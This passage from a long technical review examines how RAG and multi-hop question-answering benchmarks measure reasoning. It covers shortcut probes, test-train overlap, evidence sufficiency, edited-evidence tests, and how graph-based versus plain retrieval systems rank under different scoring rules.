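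Asking a system to name its evidence, as HotpotQA's joint score does, doesn't establish that its answer came from that evidence. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet directly on the probe, it identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with 75.7, without ever seeing all the supporting facts at once. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained BigBird to write out the chain of entities and relations leading to the answer. Reconstructing this chain correctly contributed to finding the right answer in only 37.5% of cases. The extra training did make the model less dependent on where evidence stands in a paragraph. Inserting sentences to shift the evidence lowered exact match by 8.9%, compared with 13.4% for a model trained on answers alone. The training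 didn't help with reversed questions, such as who was born later instead of who was born first.

### Asking whether a fact is missing

If a model never connects the supporting facts, removing one of them should not change how it handles the other. Trivedi and colleagues used this idea to build a harder test called contrastive support sufficiency. Each two-fact question comes in three versions. One has both supporting facts but lacks one distractor, which keeps the three texts the same length. Each of the other two lacks a different supporting fact. The model must label each version as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, and one wrong label gives the whole group a score of zero. If all three labels are right, the scorer then checks the answer to the complete version. A model that always chooses the same label therefore scores zero.

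In the Cold War example, a disconnected model given the text without the Cold War fact selects the next best match, which is about a war that started in 1950. It doesn't detect that 1950 conflicts with the year of India's independence, so it labels the text sufficient and loses the point.

An XLNet model trained to do as well as possible by disconnected reasoning alone reached an F1 of 59.8 on the original HotpotQA answers and 40.7 on the new version, a fall of 19 points. Other scores fell by 12 to 26 points. The new version therefore makes disconnected reasoning less effective, though 40.7 is still high for a model that reasons this way. The new version also reduced disconnected reasoning more than adding adversarial distractors, a method from earlier work. On the joint score for answers and supporting sentences, a disconnected model could reach 47 with the adversarial distractors, 36 with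 the missing-fact versions and 33 with both.

The test would be unfair if distractors often supplied the missing fact, but crowd workers checked 115 of them and found that only two could replace a supporting paragraph.

Both the probe and the sufficiency test assume that the model knows little beyond the text. A current language model knows when the Cold War began, so it can answer "India" with that fact removed from the text. The probe would count this answer as disconnected even if the model had properly connected the remembered fact to the other one. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledged the problem but argued that the sufficiency test reduces it, because a model that connects facts is better able to detect when the text lacks one.

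### Test questions that repeat the training questions

If a system was trained on a benchmark, a tester can check whether it could have remembered the test answers from the training data. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that 58–72% of the test answers in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions also occur as answers in the training data. They then checked 1,000 test questions from each benchmark by hand and found that 28–34% had a paraphrase with the same answer among the training questions. Most of these paraphrases differed from the test question by only a word or two, as with "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

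They split the Natural Questions test set accordingly. The table gives exact match scores in percent for several systems, including one that finds the most similar training question and copies its answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG (2020) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, reads 100 passages | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
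| T5, closed-book, 11 billion parameters | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copy from the nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The copying system can't answer anything new, yet it slightly beat BART, a trained language model. RAG scores 44.5% overall but 24.8% on questions whose answers never appeared in training. Part of this drop is unrelated to memorisation. Common answers such as countries and famous people repeat most often, so questions with unseen answers also tend to be about rarer things.

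This method needs a list of what the system was trained on. Outsiders can't make one for a general-purpose model whose training text is secret, and such a model may have been trained on the Wikipedia articles behind a benchmark, or on the benchmark itself. Testers of these models have to check the text that the system retrieved for each question.

### Right answers without enough text

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2024) call a text sufficient for a question if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is the stored one. A text that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York, for example, isn't sufficient for a question about where Bob was born. A language model can apply this definition without the stored answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93.0% of 115 test cases, compared with 80.9% for the common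 shortcut of checking whether the text contains the answer string.

Language models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose text Gemini had rated insufficient. These answers have several possible explanations. Some questions were yes-or-no or offered two options, so guessing often works. For others, the text supplied one step and the model had learned the rest in training. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film "Claudine's Return" played in the series "Married... with Children". The text lists the film's actresses but not their roles. In some cases, Gemini had rated the text incorrectly.

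The researchers thought that answers known from training explained most of the 35–62%. Yet the models still got many questions right after the researchers removed the ones the models could answer closed-book, without retrieved text. How well this filter works depends on the model's willingness to guess. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when it had no retrieved text, so the filter would remove none of its questions. With retrieved text, it declined only 18.6%.

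The rater may also have been too strict on multi-hop questions. It rated the text insufficient for 55.4% of a MuSiQue sample, although the benchmark supplies that text with the question. Each wrong "insufficient" label on a correctly answered question inflates the count of right answers given without enough text.

If a benchmark marks the supporting passages, a tester doesn't need a rater. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether the retriever had found all of those passages for each question, and compared accuracy when it had and when it had not. Four language models were told to answer using only the top three chunks of text, or to decline. The table pools the results of all four models.

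| Questions | Accuracy with complete evidence | Accuracy with incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, bridge | 0.977 | 0.346 |
| HotpotQA, comparison | 0.953 | 0.714 |
| Computer-science papers, across two papers | 0.847 | 0.584 |
| Scanned scientific pages (PubLayNet) | 0.565 | 0.000 |

The retriever found both paragraphs for 22% of the bridge questions. Overall accuracy was 48.5%, so about 56% of the right answers came without complete evidence. The instruction to decline evidently didn't prevent this.

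Jonah and colleagues suggest prior knowledge and clues in the partial text as possible explanations, but their measure can't separate the two. A HotpotQA bridge question with a shortcut can be answered from one of its two paragraphs, and that answer would count as given with incomplete evidence. A closed-book run on the same questions would help distinguish the explanations. The samples are also small, with 50 questions for each of HotpotQA's two types. Only seven comparison questions lacked complete evidence, so the 0.714 is 20 of 28 answers. The accuracy figures for the scanned pages imply that only three questions lacked it, which is too few to show that models can't answer from memory about obscure documents.

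Comparing two retrievers this way can also mislead. When Jonah and colleagues improved the retriever, it found complete evidence for 46% of the bridge questions, up from 22%. Overall accuracy rose, but accuracy with complete evidence fell from 0.977 to 0.913. They attributed the fall to harder questions moving into the group with complete evidence.

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents, which search in many steps and decide for themselves when to stop. Each of its 1,011 multiple-choice questions gives a starting paper, and the agent follows citations to the one or two papers that contain the answer. Gemini 3 Pro opened every needed paper for about 82% of the questions and answered about 96% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy was 89.1%, which implies that it also answered about 57% of the other questions correctly, compared with 25% for random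 guessing. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation gives about 34%. The agents may have found some of these answers in abstracts, which they can see without opening a paper, and reached others by ruling out the wrong options.

### Rewriting the evidence

A tester can also keep the question and change what the text says. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected the questions that each of fifteen systems answered correctly closed-book. They edited one statement in the passage to support a specific wrong answer of the same type, such as "Uncharted" instead of "Tomb Raider". A system that switches to the new answer is using the text, while one that keeps the original answer is relying on memory.

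Each system ran under two sets of instructions. Strict instructions told it to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while soft instructions let it override them with its own knowledge. On TriviaQA questions with the answer near the start of the passage, GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong answer in 20.4% of cases under strict instructions and 7.9% under soft ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 16.1% and 6.6%. For Search-R1, a model trained specifically to search, they were 51.5% and 40.0%.

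A model that resists false text is better for someone who wants correct answers, but a model that rarely switches is poorly suited to comparing retrievers, because its answers are weak evidence about the passages it received. Under strict instructions, GPT-5.6 failed to switch on about four fifths of the questions it could already answer. It probably kept its own answer in most of these cases, though some replies may have named both answers or neither, which the measure doesn't count as switching. The rates for different systems aren't directly comparable, because each system could already answer a different set of questions.

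### What happens when a system finds more of the evidence

Wrong answers can show which part of a system failed if the tester records what the system retrieved. Wei and colleagues did this with 1,000 MuSiQue questions and two versions of an agent that used the same retriever, documents and language model. The first, A-RAG, searched freely. The second also kept a list of sub-questions still to answer and was meant to continue until the list was clear. Because both used the same retriever, the first version could also have retrieved any additional passage that the second found.

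One question was who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The free-searching agent found William Cooper Nell, who had written for the paper but did not publish it, and spent its remaining searches on his marriage. The agent with the list recorded the publisher as Frederick Douglass and found the correct answer, Helen Pitts Douglass.

Wei and colleagues gave each wrong answer a single cause:

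| Cause of the wrong answer | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| A needed passage was never retrieved | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error, including answering too early | 52 | 138 |
| The agent gave up | 36 | 70 |
| The automatic judge probably erred | 81 | 91 |
| Total wrong answers | 551 | 533 |

Missing-evidence errors fell from 382 to 234, which suggests that much of what looked like retrieval failure was poor searching. But total errors fell by only 18, because reasoning errors and abstentions rose, so finding more evidence did not bring a proportionate gain in right answers. A second retriever gave a similar pattern, with missing-evidence errors falling from 383 to 274 and total errors from 577 to 572.

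But the labels exaggerate the shift. If the agent with the list marked a sub-question as answered before it had the evidence, the researchers counted a reasoning error, even though a passage was missing. The other agent had no list, so they counted the same mistake as missing evidence. If the same rule applied to both agents, the second agent's figure could be anywhere from 234 to 372. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in reasoning errors partly reflects what the list makes visible. They matched only 87.9% of the supporting paragraphs to passages in the collection, which adds some noise. Because they classified only wrong answers, the study can't show how many right answers either agent reached without the evidence.

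### Which tests cover current models

A study's publication date is a poor guide to the age of its models. Wei and colleagues published in October 2026 but ran their agents on GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024.

| Test | Newest models tested |
|---|---|
| Closed-book run | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Accuracy with and without complete evidence | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro |
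| Edited evidence | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Language-model rating of whether the text is sufficient | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) |
| Wrong answers sorted by missing evidence | GPT-4o-mini (2024) |
| Overlap with training questions | Fusion-in-Decoder (2020) |
| DiRe probe and paired sufficiency test | XLNet (2019) |

The tests run on models from 2025 and 2026 show whether a model needed the text. The DiRe probe and the sufficiency test check whether it joined the facts, but the results reported here cover only a model from 2019. Repeating them on current models would take some adaptation, since the probe needs a confidence score for every answer and penalises a model for remembering a missing fact. Editing the evidence could be another way to test whether current models join facts. Zhou and colleagues changed the statement that contains the answer, which tests only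 the last step. They suggest comparing such edits with edits to the fact that leads to the bridge entity. If changing that first fact led the model to a different final answer, this would be direct evidence that it had used one fact to find the other.

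## Do short-answer and open-ended benchmarks rank retrieval systems differently?

Shortcuts can change which system looks best if they raise some systems' scores more than others. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CausalRAG2* that short answers particularly favour graph-based RAG. In these systems, a language model extracts from the documents a network whose nodes are entities and whose links are the relations between them, and the retriever then searches this network. When a question asks for a name, a nationality or a year, the answer is often a node or part of its description, so a system that reaches the right node can score well without putting together the facts that lead to the answer. If this is right, such systems should do worse relative to others on questions that need a longer explanation.

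### A benchmark built to test the claim

Wang and colleagues built HolisQA to test the prediction. They gathered papers published in 2025, which language models were unlikely to have memorised, from biology, business, computer science, medicine and psychology, with about 1.7 million characters of text per field. They took continuous passages from these papers, each long enough to include a problem, a method and a result, and had a language model write questions with answers of two to four sentences. Each question had to require at least three sentences of the source text, which the model listed. The researchers also checked that the question could not be answered if any one of those sentences was missing.

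One question is how the activity of two enzymes differs between oil palm varieties short of phosphorus, and what this means for the plants' ability to adapt. The stored answer gives a finding for each enzyme, adds one about a plant hormone, and concludes that one variety copes better. Two experts reviewed 200 random items from the computer science set and rated 96.8% of them fully valid on average. They did not review items from the other four fields.

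HolisQA is less holistic than its name suggests. All the evidence for a question comes from one slice of a paper, so a retriever that finds that slice has most of what it needs. The removal check shows only that each sentence is necessary. An answer that lists three findings depends on three sentences even if none of them helps to interpret another. This is close to the disconnected reasoning that Trivedi and colleagues set out to detect in HotpotQA. In the enzyme example, a reader could look up the two enzymes separately and would have to combine the facts only for the conclusion.

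### How the ranking changed

Wang and colleagues ran ten systems on HolisQA and on five existing benchmarks: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MS MARCO and QASC, a set of science questions that require combining facts. This comparison doesn't cleanly separate short answers from long ones, because MS MARCO has free-form answers.

Seven of the systems are graph-based, counting the two search modes of Microsoft's GraphRAG separately. GraphRAG groups the network into communities and uses a language model to summarise each one. Its global search answers from these summaries, while its local search starts from individual entities and their neighbours. LightRAG matches keywords from the question to entities and relations. HippoRAG 2 uses the network to find passages of the original text, and LeanRAG arranges entities in a hierarchy of clusters. CausalRAG2 is the new system, and CausalRAG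 is an earlier one by some of the same researchers. CausalRAG2 adds links between distant parts of the network where a language model identifies a plausible causal connection, then uses a language model to select the relevant evidence before answering.

The table shows their token F1 scores, in percent, averaged over the five existing benchmarks and over the five HolisQA fields. Plain RAG here means neural search over pieces of text, without a graph.

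| System | Existing benchmarks | HolisQA |
|---|---|---|
| CausalRAG2 | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| LeanRAG | 31.1 | 37.9 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 25.0 | 18.4 |
| CausalRAG | 24.1 | 36.7 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| LightRAG | 22.7 | 23.2 |
| Plain RAG | 8.3 | 33.8 |
| BM25 | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| No retrieval | 7.7 | 17.0 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 4.3 | 23.3 |

The ranking changes. Plain RAG moves from seventh place to fourth, HippoRAG 2 drops from third to ninth, and the rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.61, where 1 would mean an identical order. Wang and colleagues describe a collective and significant decline among entity-centred systems, naming LightRAG, GraphRAG's local search and LeanRAG, but all three have slightly or clearly higher averages on HolisQA. Only HippoRAG 2's average falls.

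However, raw scores from the two groups aren't really comparable. The model with no retrieval rose from 7.7 to 17.0, although it can hardly have had more information about papers from 2025. Two texts of several sentences on the same topic share many words even when one is wrong, so longer stored answers raise the lowest score a system is likely to get. LightRAG's lead over the no-retrieval model shrinks from 15.0 points to 6.3, that of GraphRAG's local search from 15.2 to 7.8, and HippoRAG 2's from 17.3 to 1.4. LeanRAG's lead shrinks by only about two points. This rough adjustment gives some support to the claim of a decline. It also shrinks CausalRAG2's lead from 31.9 points to 22.8, which doesn't fit the researchers' statement that their system alone stays robust on both kinds of question.

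Context recall measures the share of the needed evidence that the retrieved text covers, so it doesn't depend on the length of the answer. Plain RAG also moves up on this measure, from seventh to fourth, and its average rises from 35.1 to 50.4. The change in its ranking therefore isn't just due to how F1 treats long answers.

That still doesn't show that HolisQA rewards deeper understanding. Its evidence is continuous text, which is what plain RAG retrieves. Wang and colleagues also built one graph per collection and gave it to all the graph-based systems. The HotpotQA graph has about seven entities per thousand characters, compared with between 1.0 and 1.3 in the HolisQA fields, so systems that search by entity had less to search in HolisQA. Academic prose may have fewer named things to extract, or the extraction prompt may suit it badly.

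### Scores that depend on how a system writes

Plain RAG's average of 8.3 on the existing benchmarks is barely higher than the score without retrieval. On HotpotQA, the retrieved evidence doesn't explain it:

| System on HotpotQA | Context recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 48.2 | 28.4 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 44.1 | 33.1 |
| Plain RAG | 43.2 | 6.7 |
| CausalRAG2 | 40.3 | 64.8 |
| No retrieval | 0 | 14.4 |

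CausalRAG2 found slightly less of the evidence than plain RAG but scored almost ten times as high, so the difference must arise mostly after retrieval. CausalRAG2's final prompt asks for a concise, direct answer, which suits token F1, and includes a draft answer with a word limit. If plain RAG answered in full sentences, that would explain much of the gap. Length may not explain all of it, because the language-model judge also scored plain RAG's answers low for relevance, at 14.7 compared with 43.8 for LightRAG. A system that often declined to answer would score badly on both measures.

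Plain RAG scored far higher in *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025), with an F1 of 60.0 on HotpotQA and 64.8 on Natural Questions, compared with 6.7 and 7.6 in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Han, Shomer and colleagues gave it ten pieces of text per question instead of three and had an open model with 8 billion parameters write the answers.

The effect of answer length is easiest to see when researchers report two scores for the same systems, as Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, did. One counts a reply as correct if it contains the stored answer anywhere, and the other is token F1. These are the results on Natural Questions, all with a language model of 7 billion parameters:

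| System | Reply contains the answer | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSearch agent, plain retrieval | 58.3 | 8.7 |
| Search-R1, trained to search | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| One search, best graph system | 48.3 | 27.9 |
| One search, plain RAG | 46.6 | 39.3 |

Changing the scoring rule can reorder systems on the same short-answer questions, without any open-ended benchmark. GraphSearch, which splits a question into smaller ones and checks the evidence for each, ranks first on one measure and last on the other. With a single search, the best graph-based system beats plain retrieval by 1.7 points on the first measure and trails it by 11.4 on the second. The best of the five graph-based systems may be a different one on each measure, but GraphSearch is the same system on both.

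The order of the systems could also change with a different answering model or better prompts for the competing systems. Wang and colleagues used one small model, gpt-5-nano, to write the answers for every system. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, the retrieved text contained the answer for 77–91% of the questions from three multi-hop benchmarks, but a Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered only 35–78% correctly. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 31.4% to 55.8% when the researchers gave it a more structured prompt and trimmed the text, with no further searching. That 24-point gain is larger than most of the gaps between retrieval systems in the table of averages above.

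These choices matter especially because the researchers' own system, CausalRAG2, had the highest F1 on nine of the ten question sets. Nothing suggests that they tuned the comparison unfairly, but CausalRAG2 has an extra step in which a language model selects evidence and drafts a short answer. An ordinary retriever followed by the same step would have been a useful control.

### One protocol for short answers and summaries

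Han and colleagues compared plain and graph-based RAG on short-answer and summarization tasks, using the same chunk size, embedding model and answering models. The short-answer tests included Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MultiHop-RAG (whose questions need several documents) and NovelQA (whose questions are about novels). For summarization, they used questions about meetings and stories and compared each output with human-written summaries. The first two columns give F1, the next two accuracy, and the last two ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in pairs of consecutive words. All scores are percentages.

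| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG | NovelQA | Meeting summaries (QMSum) | Story summaries (ODSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 6.3 | 9.8 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 56.5 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 53.0 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 39.2 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

Global search is last on every set, whether the answers are short or long, and the other three systems mostly stay within a few points of each other. Plain RAG does best on Natural Questions, which rarely need more than one passage, while HippoRAG 2 leads by about three points on the two multi-hop sets. Neither gains much when the task changes to summaries. However, most of the summary questions ask about particular people or events, and scoring by word overlap favors summaries that stay close to the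 source, so these questions don't test whether a system can describe a whole collection.

Results on MultiHop-RAG vary much more by question type than the overall scores suggest. Global search correctly answered 53.3% of questions about the order or timing of events, compared with 30.7% for plain RAG. But on questions that the documents can't answer, where the system should say so, it was right only 19.3% of the time, compared with 96.0% for plain RAG. It apparently tends to answer even without evidence.

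The same study casts doubt on the idea that reaching the right node is enough to do well on short answers. Han and colleagues tested a system that retrieves only entities and relations, with none of the original text, and it had the worst F1 on both HotpotQA (25.0) and Natural Questions (34.3). One reason is that the language model that built the network included only about 66% of the answers. When the researchers also gave this system the text behind each relation, its scores rose to 42.6 and 50.3, still well below plain RAG. The graph systems that do well on short answers mostly use the network to find text.

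### Questions of increasing difficulty

In *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a criticism similar to that of Wang and colleagues. They argue that existing benchmarks test how hard a fact is to find but not how hard it is to reason with. A typical multi-hop question asks who founded the company Kjaer Weis and where that person was born, which takes two look-ups. Explaining why the company failed in a particular market would mean connecting financial reports, competitors, consumer trends and regulation.

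Their benchmark, GraphRAG-Bench, has four levels of question. Fact retrieval questions require a single fact, such as the region of France where Mont St. Michel is. Complex reasoning questions require connecting several facts, such as how an agreement between two characters relates to the way people see England's rulers. The last two levels require a summary drawn from scattered passages and creative writing, such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article. The texts are novels from before the 20th century and a set of medical guidelines. The accuracy score measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning and in facts. Each cell below gives the score for the novels, then for the guidelines.

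| System | Fact retrieval | Complex reasoning | Summary | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG with reranking | 60.9 / 64.7 | 42.9 / 58.6 | 51.3 / 65.8 | 38.3 / 60.6 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 60.1 / 66.3 | 53.4 / 62.0 | 64.1 / 63.1 | 48.3 / 68.1 |
| LightRAG | 58.6 / 63.3 | 49.1 / 61.3 | 48.9 / 63.1 | 23.8 / 67.9 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 49.3 / 38.6 | 50.9 / 47.0 | 64.4 / 41.9 | 39.1 / 53.1 |

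Reranking uses a further model to reorder the retrieved passages before the best ones go to the language model. On the novels, HippoRAG 2 is about level with plain RAG on single facts and 10–13 points ahead on everything else. This is nearly the reverse of the HolisQA result, where plain RAG overtook HippoRAG 2 once the questions became open-ended. The pattern is weaker on the guidelines, where HippoRAG 2 leads by about three points on complex reasoning and plain RAG leads by a similar margin on summaries. Xiang and colleagues conclude that graph-based systems excel at complex tasks, but this is too broad for their data, since Microsoft GraphRAG is behind plain RAG at all four levels on the guidelines.

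The most likely reason for the disagreement is where the evidence lies. HolisQA questions need long answers, but the evidence for each answer sits in one stretch of text, which suits plain RAG. The harder questions in GraphRAG-Bench need evidence from distant parts of a novel, and a retriever can follow links between entities from one part to another. If so, the number of separate passages a question needs is a better predictor of which system will do well than the length of the answer.

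### What the graph adds to short-answer questions

Results on short-answer benchmarks fit this explanation. In *WildGraphBench* (2026), which uses noisy web pages, HippoRAG 2 was the only graph-based system more accurate than plain RAG on single-fact questions. Graph-based systems did better on questions that needed several facts, and plain RAG had higher recall on summaries because it covered more of the text.

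Fan and colleagues report the largest gap. With one search per question, the best graph system beat plain RAG by an average of 0.5 points on three sets of mostly single-fact questions and 27.2 points on three multi-hop sets. On HotpotQA, 46.7% of the graph system's replies contained the answer, compared with 19.0% for plain RAG. But plain RAG searched all of Wikipedia, while the graph systems indexed only the paragraphs supplied with the benchmark's questions, a much smaller collection that includes the paragraphs needed to answer them. Fan and colleagues also picked the best of five graph systems separately for each dataset. In Han and colleagues' more even comparison, the best graph system beat plain RAG on HotpotQA by three F1 points, so most of the 27-point gap probably comes from the difference in collections.

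Jonah and colleagues isolated the graph's contribution by using the same graph in two ways. When they used it to fetch up to two extra chunks of text linked to entities in the question, accuracy on HotpotQA bridge questions rose by an average of 17 points across four language models. Accuracy on comparison questions rose by only one point, because the ordinary search had usually found both paragraphs already. When they used the graph only to add facts to the prompt from documents the search had already found, accuracy on bridge questions rose by two points. With 50 questions of each type, a two-point change is one question per model, but the larger gain appeared in all four models and was at least 12 points in each.

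Graph-based retrieval helps when a question doesn't name an entity needed to answer it, so an ordinary search misses a passage. This is a more specific explanation than the claim that short answers favour graphs. HotpotQA bridge questions are built this way, but most Natural Questions are not.

Finding more evidence doesn't guarantee better answers, though. For complex-reasoning questions about the novels in GraphRAG-Bench, the original HippoRAG recovered 87.9% of the needed evidence but had an accuracy of only 38.5, while HippoRAG 2 recovered 69.8% and scored 53.4. A benchmark that scored only recall would therefore rank the two systems in the opposite order from one that scored only answers. HippoRAG 2's prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with 7,200 for the original, and a much larger share of their content was relevant to the question. *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026), which covers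 collections that mix text with structured records, also found that wider retrieval did not improve answers proportionally.

### How stable are the open-ended rankings?

Results on open-ended benchmarks vary at least as much as results on short-answer ones. The Microsoft team that introduced GraphRAG found that a language-model judge, working without reference answers, preferred global search to both local search and plain RAG on questions about a whole collection. When Han and colleagues used such a judge, it preferred plain RAG for covering the details of a question and global search for diversity, but some verdicts reversed when they swapped the order of the two summaries. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) retested three graph-based systems against plain RAG, using questions tied more closely to the documents and a procedure meant to remove such biases. The graph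 systems' gains were smaller than earlier papers had reported.

Longer answers don't solve the problem of memory either. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that a judge comparing two answers can tell whether each looks well supported, but not whether the necessary facts came from the retrieved text or from the model's training.

Even two studies that use the same open-ended benchmark can disagree. *RAGU* (2026) tested a new graph-based system of the same name on the medical half of GraphRAG-Bench. The system scored 18.2 points below HippoRAG 2 on fact retrieval and 14.7 below it on complex reasoning, nearly matched it on summaries, and beat it on creative writing with a score of 59.0. When Xiang and colleagues tested HippoRAG 2 on those creative tasks, it scored 68.1, the highest of nine systems. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini to write the answers, but in *RAGU* a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters,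 built the networks for all the systems compared. HippoRAG 2's score on the creative tasks was more than nine points lower in *RAGU*, a drop as large as many of the differences between systems that these benchmarks are meant to detect.

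## What is lost when every question is scored on its own?

The rankings described so far are all based on averages over questions. An average measures how often a system answers correctly, but not whether it understands any one document well enough to answer whatever a reader might ask about it.

### How researchers build the usual test collection

*ConRAG* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup typical of many RAG papers. It samples 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. For each benchmark, it pools the supporting and distractor paragraphs that came with those questions into one collection for the system to search. The pools contain 9,811 passages for HotpotQA, 6,119 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11,656 for MuSiQue.

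The passages in such a pool are mostly unrelated. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten paragraphs, so 1,000 questions would bring 10,000 paragraphs if none occurred twice. The actual number is so close to that that very few paragraphs can belong to more than one question. One question may be about a Seattle rock band and the next about a nature reserve in Congo, and nothing a system finds for the first helps with the second.

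Zhu and colleagues gave each reply two scores, one for whether it contained the stored answer and one for whether a language-model judge considered it equivalent to that answer. They averaged each score over each benchmark's questions, then averaged the six results from the three benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, their system scored 60.1 overall, an average of figures as far apart as 38.9 on MuSiQue and 74.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

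Unrelated questions do have a statistical advantage, because each one adds new information. A score of 60% on 1,000 of them has a margin of error of about three points. *A Matryoshka Hierarchical RAG for Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) notes that earlier studies typically relied on a single sample of that size, and uses five samples instead.

### What an average hides

Suppose a benchmark has ten documents with ten questions about each. System A answers every question about seven of the documents and none about the other three. System B answers seven of the ten questions about every document.

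| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 70% | 70% |
| Documents with all ten questions right | 70% | 0% |
| Documents with at least seven questions right | 70% | 100% |

The two systems have the same average, but the other two measures rank them in opposite orders. Someone who needs to rely on everything a system reports about a contract would prefer A, provided they can tell which contracts it fails on, while someone who wants a rough idea of every contract would prefer B. For a person who asks one question about a randomly chosen document, the two are equally good, and the average is the right measure.

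A system rarely answers every question about a document correctly unless its accuracy is very high. If it gets each question right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it answers all n questions correctly with probability pⁿ. For ten questions, that is about 3% when p is 0.7 and 60% when p is 0.95.

A researcher can't calculate the lower two rows of the table from a HotpotQA pool, because hardly any of its paragraphs have several questions.

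### The argument about incentives

Wang and colleagues argue that this design "largely reduces the incentive" to build systems that understand a whole text, although such understanding is closer to how people use them. They describe a typical dataset as thousands of independent questions, each with its own answer and context. Researchers join the contexts end to end, build a graph from the result, and then test it on isolated questions. *MH-RAG-DIVE* (2026) similarly objects that multi-hop tests mostly examine single queries, while people usually question a RAG system over a continuing conversation.

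Part of this argument is true by construction. A pool of unrelated paragraphs has no overall plot, thesis or chain of events, so the ability to understand such things can't raise a system's score. The claim about incentives is a prediction about what researchers will do, and Wang and colleagues didn't test it. A system that understands whole texts should also do well on single questions, so averaging the scores doesn't penalise it. But the average doesn't reward it for doing more than a simpler system that finds the right passage. Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, HolisQA, also scores its questions one at a time.

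Wang and colleagues don't define holistic comprehension precisely. Gardner, Berant and colleagues offer a useful starting definition of understanding in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (2019). They propose that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about it. They call this condition sufficient but not necessary, because there are other ways to show understanding. They exclude questions that need an unrelated outside fact, such as the population of a country that the passage only names.

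Gardner and colleagues point out that most datasets test only the structure of single sentences, such as who did what to whom. Understanding a paragraph also involves following an entity from sentence to sentence, seeing how the sentences fit together, and drawing out implications. For example, if Bill loves Mary and Mary has just learned that she has cancer, readers conclude that Bill will be sad. They may also recognise whether the author is narrating or persuading.

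Holistic comprehension extends this idea to longer texts and to collections. It means understanding how the parts fit together, not just locating single facts, so that a reader could answer arbitrary questions about the whole. Gardner and colleagues defined a narrower task, limited to a single passage no longer than a typical Wikipedia page and excluding retrieval. Kamalloo and colleagues also looked for a narrower property, whether one question needed a whole article. Under the broader definition, the natural unit to score is the text, with many questions about each.

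### Which benchmarks researchers choose

Several papers from late 2026 still use unlinked benchmarks. Wei and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested only on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. So did *A Matryoshka Hierarchical RAG for Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering*, *FuseRAG* (2026), *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) and *DeFT-RAG* (2026). These six examples can't show what share of the field does the same.

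One likely reason is that a familiar test makes systems easier to compare. For most of the systems they compared using GPT-4o-mini, Zhu and colleagues copied scores from an earlier paper with the same setup. A new benchmark would have required rerunning those systems. *FuseRAG* likewise includes an older answering model, Llama-3-8B, partly because recent studies used it.

Some researchers add harder tests, but the questions in them are still unconnected with one another. *QueryFlow* (2026) uses the same three benchmarks plus ConcurrentQA. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) extends HotpotQA questions to chains of up to five Wikipedia pages and searches 554,812 passages, far more than usual.

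The same questions also appear in tests of how well models read long inputs. *HELM Long Context*, by Mai and Attia, ranks language models on five tasks. Two of them place SQuAD or HotpotQA questions among enough distractor passages to fill 128,000 tokens, and score the answers by string matching. The input is as long as a novel but consists of separate passages. Two of the other tasks use novels, one with multiple-choice questions about the plot and one with summaries.

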